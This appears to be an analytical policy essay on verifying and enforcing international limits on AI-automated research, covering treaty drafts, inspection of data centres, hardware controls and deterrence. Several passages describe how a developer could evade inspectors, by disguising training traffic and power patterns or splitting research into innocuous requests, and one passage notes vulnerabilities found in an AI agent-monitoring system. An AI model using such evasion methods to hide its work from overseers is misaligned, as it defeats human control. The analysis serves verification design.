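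The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. But they show how hard it would be to write this threshold into a treaty. An inspector can check a benchmark score, but would need the company's forecasts to check an expectation, and those forecasts were redacted.

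There is still a good reason to count expectations, because Anthropic acknowledged in an addition to its filing on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration until after it happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although it agrees that the catastrophic risks from its models at that date were low. Zinner adds that the figures in the private version of that risk report imply a 1.97-fold acceleration, just under the threshold, and that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the company had not crossed it. Two rival governments are unlikely to settle such a question if those researchers cannot do so with the company's data.

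Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to record its critical AI development activity, search the records for dangerous behaviour by staff or AI systems, and strengthen its security and its tests of alignment. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but writes in the policy that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

### How far this is from full automation

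None of this shows that AI can do the research alone. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Anthropic does not think Mythos 5.2 is close to replacing its research staff.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects full automation considerably sooner, because AI is both better at research and improving faster than Davidson had realised, but updates only moderately on whether automation would then set off an intelligence explosion. A twofold acceleration rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop AI labour from helping much at all, but such a shortage could still take effect later. Many algorithms may also work only at larger scales of training, in which case progress would slow if training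 runs stopped growing. On the other hand, some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier. Davidson counts this as slight evidence for an explosion, because research effort produced more progress than expected.

METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that work requiring judgement will be automated as quickly as coding was, and METR's tests give some reason to doubt that.

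A treaty can be adopted before the answer is known. If AI already lets researchers do ten times as much work, a halt on training still leaves a workforce that can find better methods far faster than the drafters assumed.

### How inspectors can recognise training

Inspectors can learn a lot about a data centre without seeing anyone's data, because training and inference load the machines differently. The clearest difference is in the traffic between groups of chips, so linking the groups with slow cables can hinder large training runs while still letting finished text through. Groups that train one model together must keep combining their adjustments to its parameters. For a model with 405 billion parameters at two bytes each, one such exchange is about 810 gigabytes, which would take nearly two hours over a cable that carries one gigabit per second. A large training run needs many thousands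 of exchanges. Even 12 million tokens of text a second, the output Aguirre's speed limit would allow from a model of that size, would use less than half of the same cable's capacity.

Developers can partly get around this because they have learned to combine results less often. Suppose each group takes 500 steps of ten seconds before it exchanges anything, and compresses the update to a quarter of its size. The exchange then takes 27 minutes after every 83 minutes of work, so the developer loses only about a quarter of its time to the cable. Reinforcement learning also makes detection harder, because the model spends much of the run generating answers, which looks like inference. Many groups could generate answers and send them as text to one small group that does the training.

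Power use can also help distinguish training from serving customers, because chips that train together tend to compute and pause at the same time, while customer demand rises and falls over the day. An operator could disguise the pattern by running useless computations, so power readings are better for confirming that supposedly idle chips are idle.

A stronger check is to rerun part of the declared work. The operator would log every job and give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, the inputs and the outputs, so that it could not alter the log later. Inspectors would then choose jobs at random, repeat them on chips that both sides trust, and compare the results. If a fraction f of the logged jobs is false and inspectors repeat n of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

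1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the logged jobs are false, rerunning 300 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. The comparison has to allow for small rounding differences, since the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. Rerunning jobs also checks only the work the operator declared, so inspectors would have to compare the logged work with the chips' total capacity and account for whatever is missing.

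### Why research is harder to recognise

Inspectors could not tell from a log whether a job was research, even if the log were completely accurate. If an operator used a model to design a training algorithm, rerunning the job would only confirm that the operator had declared the computation correctly.

The amount of inference can also be small. At Chan and colleagues' rate of 500,000 tokens for a day's research, the equivalent of 5,000 researchers would use 2.5 billion tokens a day, about 1/4,000 of OpenAI's output. An inspector who sampled equal-sized pieces of that output at random would need about 12,000 for a 95% chance of seeing any research. Another AI could easily read that many, but if it wrongly flagged one innocent piece in 1,000, it would raise about four false alarms for every real case, and each alarm might lead to someone reading a customer's private work.

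Recognising AI research from the requests sent to a model would be difficult. A request to speed up a matrix multiplication could come from a weather service or from a team preparing a new language model. A company that wanted to hide its purpose could divide the research into such requests and combine the answers elsewhere. University researchers also ask models about training methods every day, so the treaty would have to define whose questions count as violations.

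Separating a company's own use of its models from its customers' use is easier than classifying every conversation. An auditor who knows how much computing power goes to each can tell whether a large internal research effort exists. Companies may resist sharing even this. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR was there by invitation and could only disclose that the check had been dropped. Treaty inspectors would need the right to obtain that figure and to pass it to the other governments without the company's redactions.

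Anthropic's planned records of its AI development would be valuable to such inspectors if the records are complete. Companies already have trouble monitoring their own agents. METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI has since patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the patches.

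Inspectors could also monitor experiments. An idea for a better algorithm is of little use until it has been tested, usually in a training run, which inspectors are better at recognising. In Cotra's formula, a tenfold rise in labour combined with a tenfold cut in experiments leaves the speed of discovery unchanged. A limit on a company's total computing power for experiments could therefore offset some automation that nobody can measure directly. The ceilings in the drafts apply to each training run rather than to the total, so a company could make a thousand runs of 10^21 FLOP without asking MIRI's inspectors for approval. The formula's equal weighting of labour and experiments is also a guess, and AI may get better at choosing which experiments to run.

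### How ready the methods are

Most of the equipment for these checks does not yet exist in a form that two rival states would trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and co-authors, examines how states could verify rules on work that uses thousands of advanced chips. It finds that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods, so that if one failed, the others might still catch a violation. One method relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. When the paper was published, engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

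In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop large training runs worldwide. They think export controls, chip registers and checks on customers resemble things that governments and companies already do, but controls built into the hardware need more research and investment. Scher and colleagues cite two to five years for sufficiently secure chips, and Astral Codex Ten estimated one to two years for the monitoring in Plan A.

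If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow 64-fold in two years. Methods that rely on people could start sooner, because interviews, resident auditors and whistleblower protection need new laws but no new chips. They are also best suited to distinguishing research from other inference, since a company's engineers usually know what their agents are working on. That advantage will shrink if fewer people take part in the research.

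### Stopping a violator

Al Ramiah and colleagues divide enforcement into measures that block a violation and measures that punish it afterwards. They compare this to income tax, which employers withhold from wages and the authorities pursue later if any is unpaid. In their plan, chips with a built-in FLOP cap or an expired licence could not complete a forbidden run. If someone bypassed the controls, regulators would seize the chips or fine the data centre.

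Punishing violations afterwards works less well for research than for training. A government can seize chips and delete a model, but it cannot take back a training method that fits on a few pages and several people have read. The plans therefore differ most in what they could do while the research is still under way.

| Plan | How it would stop a violator | Who must act | Effect on an existing model that does AI research |
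|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's treaty draft, 2023 | National bans and rehearsed shutdowns, with suspected violations reported to the UN Security Council | Each government | Taken out of use if its training exceeded 10^24 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | Lost licences, shutdown orders, prosecution | The national regulator, through developers and cloud companies | Stopped, if the regulator finds out |
| MIRI's draft | Shutdown of chips that inspectors cannot verify, then sanctions, sabotage or force | The United States and China, or any member in the case of force | Stopped, if inspectors act on their doubts |
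| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Limits built into chips, then seizure and fines | Chipmakers and regulators | Little, because the plan targets training |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A pause on the model's development | The government, after a safety institute's finding | May continue |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Expiry of chip licences, court orders, damages | Governors of the chips and the courts | Continues below the speed limit |

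An order that closes one data centre may not stop a company's research, because the company could soon continue in another. A one-terabyte model can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. Expiring chip licences work better, because every cluster would need a new licence. They fail against a government that makes its own chips without the lock that enforces the licences.

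Sanctions are slower still, and they will become less effective against China as it builds its own supply of chips. A state that expected its AI to transform its economy within a year might also decide it could endure sanctions until then. If a major power deliberately breaks its promise, which is the hardest case, only MIRI's draft provides for anything stronger, by allowing other states to attack.

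### Deterrence without a treaty

Some strategists would rely on the threat of attack from the start. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, predicts that no great power would stand by while a rival used AI to gain lasting dominance. A state that saw a rival trying to set off an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI, would threaten to disrupt the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

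States would monitor one another's projects mainly through espionage. If they saw a bid for dominance, they could start with cyberattacks, then disrupt the chip supply or sabotage the data centre, and as a last resort bomb it or its power stations. The threat works only if the projects stay vulnerable, so states would avoid putting them beyond the reach of attack, and might later install switches that several governments control. Companies could continue to develop AI at a similar, regulated pace in each country.

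This approach doesn't need a FLOP ceiling or require states to sign a treaty. It targets automated research directly, whereas the treaty drafts mostly address it by regulating training. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states would behave this way anyway, and Scher and colleagues make a similar argument about their Protective Actions.

Critics object first that nobody can tell when a company has crossed the line. Nuclear deterrence depends on events that are hard to mistake, such as a missile launch, but automated research grows gradually inside a company's computers. METR's team had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic and still could not say whether progress there was 1.3 or three times its old rate. A foreign intelligence service would know less, so it might attack a company that was only writing software faster, or wait until a rival's lead was too large to reverse.

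Defenders of deterrence reply that states have lived with vague red lines before, and that uncertainty about where the line falls makes a careful government stay well back from it. Governments could also clarify the line by talking. This reply is reasonable where a government can choose to hold back, but less so here, because ordinary competition already pushes companies towards the line. To stay behind it, a government would have to slow its own industry without being sure that its rival was doing the same.

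The other main objection is escalation. A country whose most valuable data centre has just failed may not know whether it suffered an accident, a limited warning or the opening of a war. States can lower the danger of an unnecessary war by announcing a ladder of responses beforehand, with quiet sabotage long before missiles. But small acts of sabotage only delay a company that has copies of its model elsewhere, and the steps that would stop the project for good are the most likely to bring retaliation.

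### Deterrence with an international body

A proposal posted online in 2026 would combine this deterrence with an international organisation that controls computing power. Most of the world's frontier chips would go into a few secure facilities, where the organisation would coordinate AI development. At first, it would use a streamlined decision process modelled on that of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union. It would also set a limit, adjusted over time, on the capability of any AI built or run outside the facilities.

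Both the organisation and its member states could stop a project. The organisation would cut off access to its chips and models. Member states would have switches that they operate together and, in extreme cases, could act alone. Giving both this power is meant to prevent the organisation from becoming a tyranny or being captured by one government. France, Britain and the EU could begin with an open coalition and pressure the powers that stay out, partly by announcing in advance what they would treat as a reason to intervene.

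This plan would make AI research done by running existing models easier to detect than it is under the original MAIM. The organisation would run the machines, so it could read its own records of what the models were doing, while an outside state has to rely on spies. Concentrating the chips would also leave less computing power for a secret project.

The plan faces the same objections as MAGIC, since one body would hold the most dangerous systems and people would have to trust its restraint. It also depends on finding the chips that members withhold. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then employed some 40,000 people in a secret weapons programme, whose size Western governments learned only from defectors. An automated AI project would need far fewer people, and so would have fewer potential defectors. The proposal calls for ambiguous threats, so that a rival cannot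 go right up to the limit, but ambiguous threats from several states at once would make the misunderstandings behind the escalation objection more likely. European governments also probably could not credibly threaten American data centres on which their own economies depend.

### Which drafts need new clauses on inference

Besides a ban, a useful clause would have to define when a company is using AI to improve general-purpose AI, require complete records of the models' internal work, and let inspectors see how much computing power goes to customers, experiments and the company's own agents. In an emergency, governments could apply the AI Futures Project's simple halt, in which all of a company's computing power serves outside customers. Inspectors could check this without judging the subject of each job, but they would still have to make sure that no customer was doing the company's research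 for it.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty needs the most new text. It would have to list AI research ability as grounds for a pause, require tests of models that companies keep for internal use, and stop the use of a dangerous model as well as its further development. Al Ramiah and colleagues' pause button would also leave existing models in use. It would halt large training runs, but today's models could still be used to look for ways around the halt.

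*Keep the Future Human* already limits how fast AI may run, but the limit is far too high to restrain research. Officials could keep that limit for customer services and set a much lower one for a company's own research. Even 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP per second, the level that matches the leading companies' technical staff, might be too high, since AI multiplies the output of the people it works with. Aguirre's footnote against autonomous self-improvement would also have to become one of the plan's main provisions.

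MIRI's draft bans much of the relevant research no matter who does it, so the gap is narrower. The draft's article on research should expressly cover improvements to inference, prompts, tools and ways of organising many copies of a model. Article VII would also have to state how much doubt inspectors may accept before they close a data centre that runs the leading models.

*A Narrow Path* already forbids AI systems from improving other AI systems, so it needs no new prohibition. But it lacks a way to detect violations, because its application licence may not cover a model used only inside the laboratory. Requiring a licence for internal use, with records open to the regulator, would mostly solve this problem.

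ControlAI's 2023 treaty is the oldest of the drafts and the vaguest about enforcement, but it would take nearly all of today's leading models out of use because it forbids anyone to possess or run a model above 10^24 FLOP. It therefore needs no clause on inference for those models, though it would need one for smaller models, which better training methods will eventually make good enough to do the same research.
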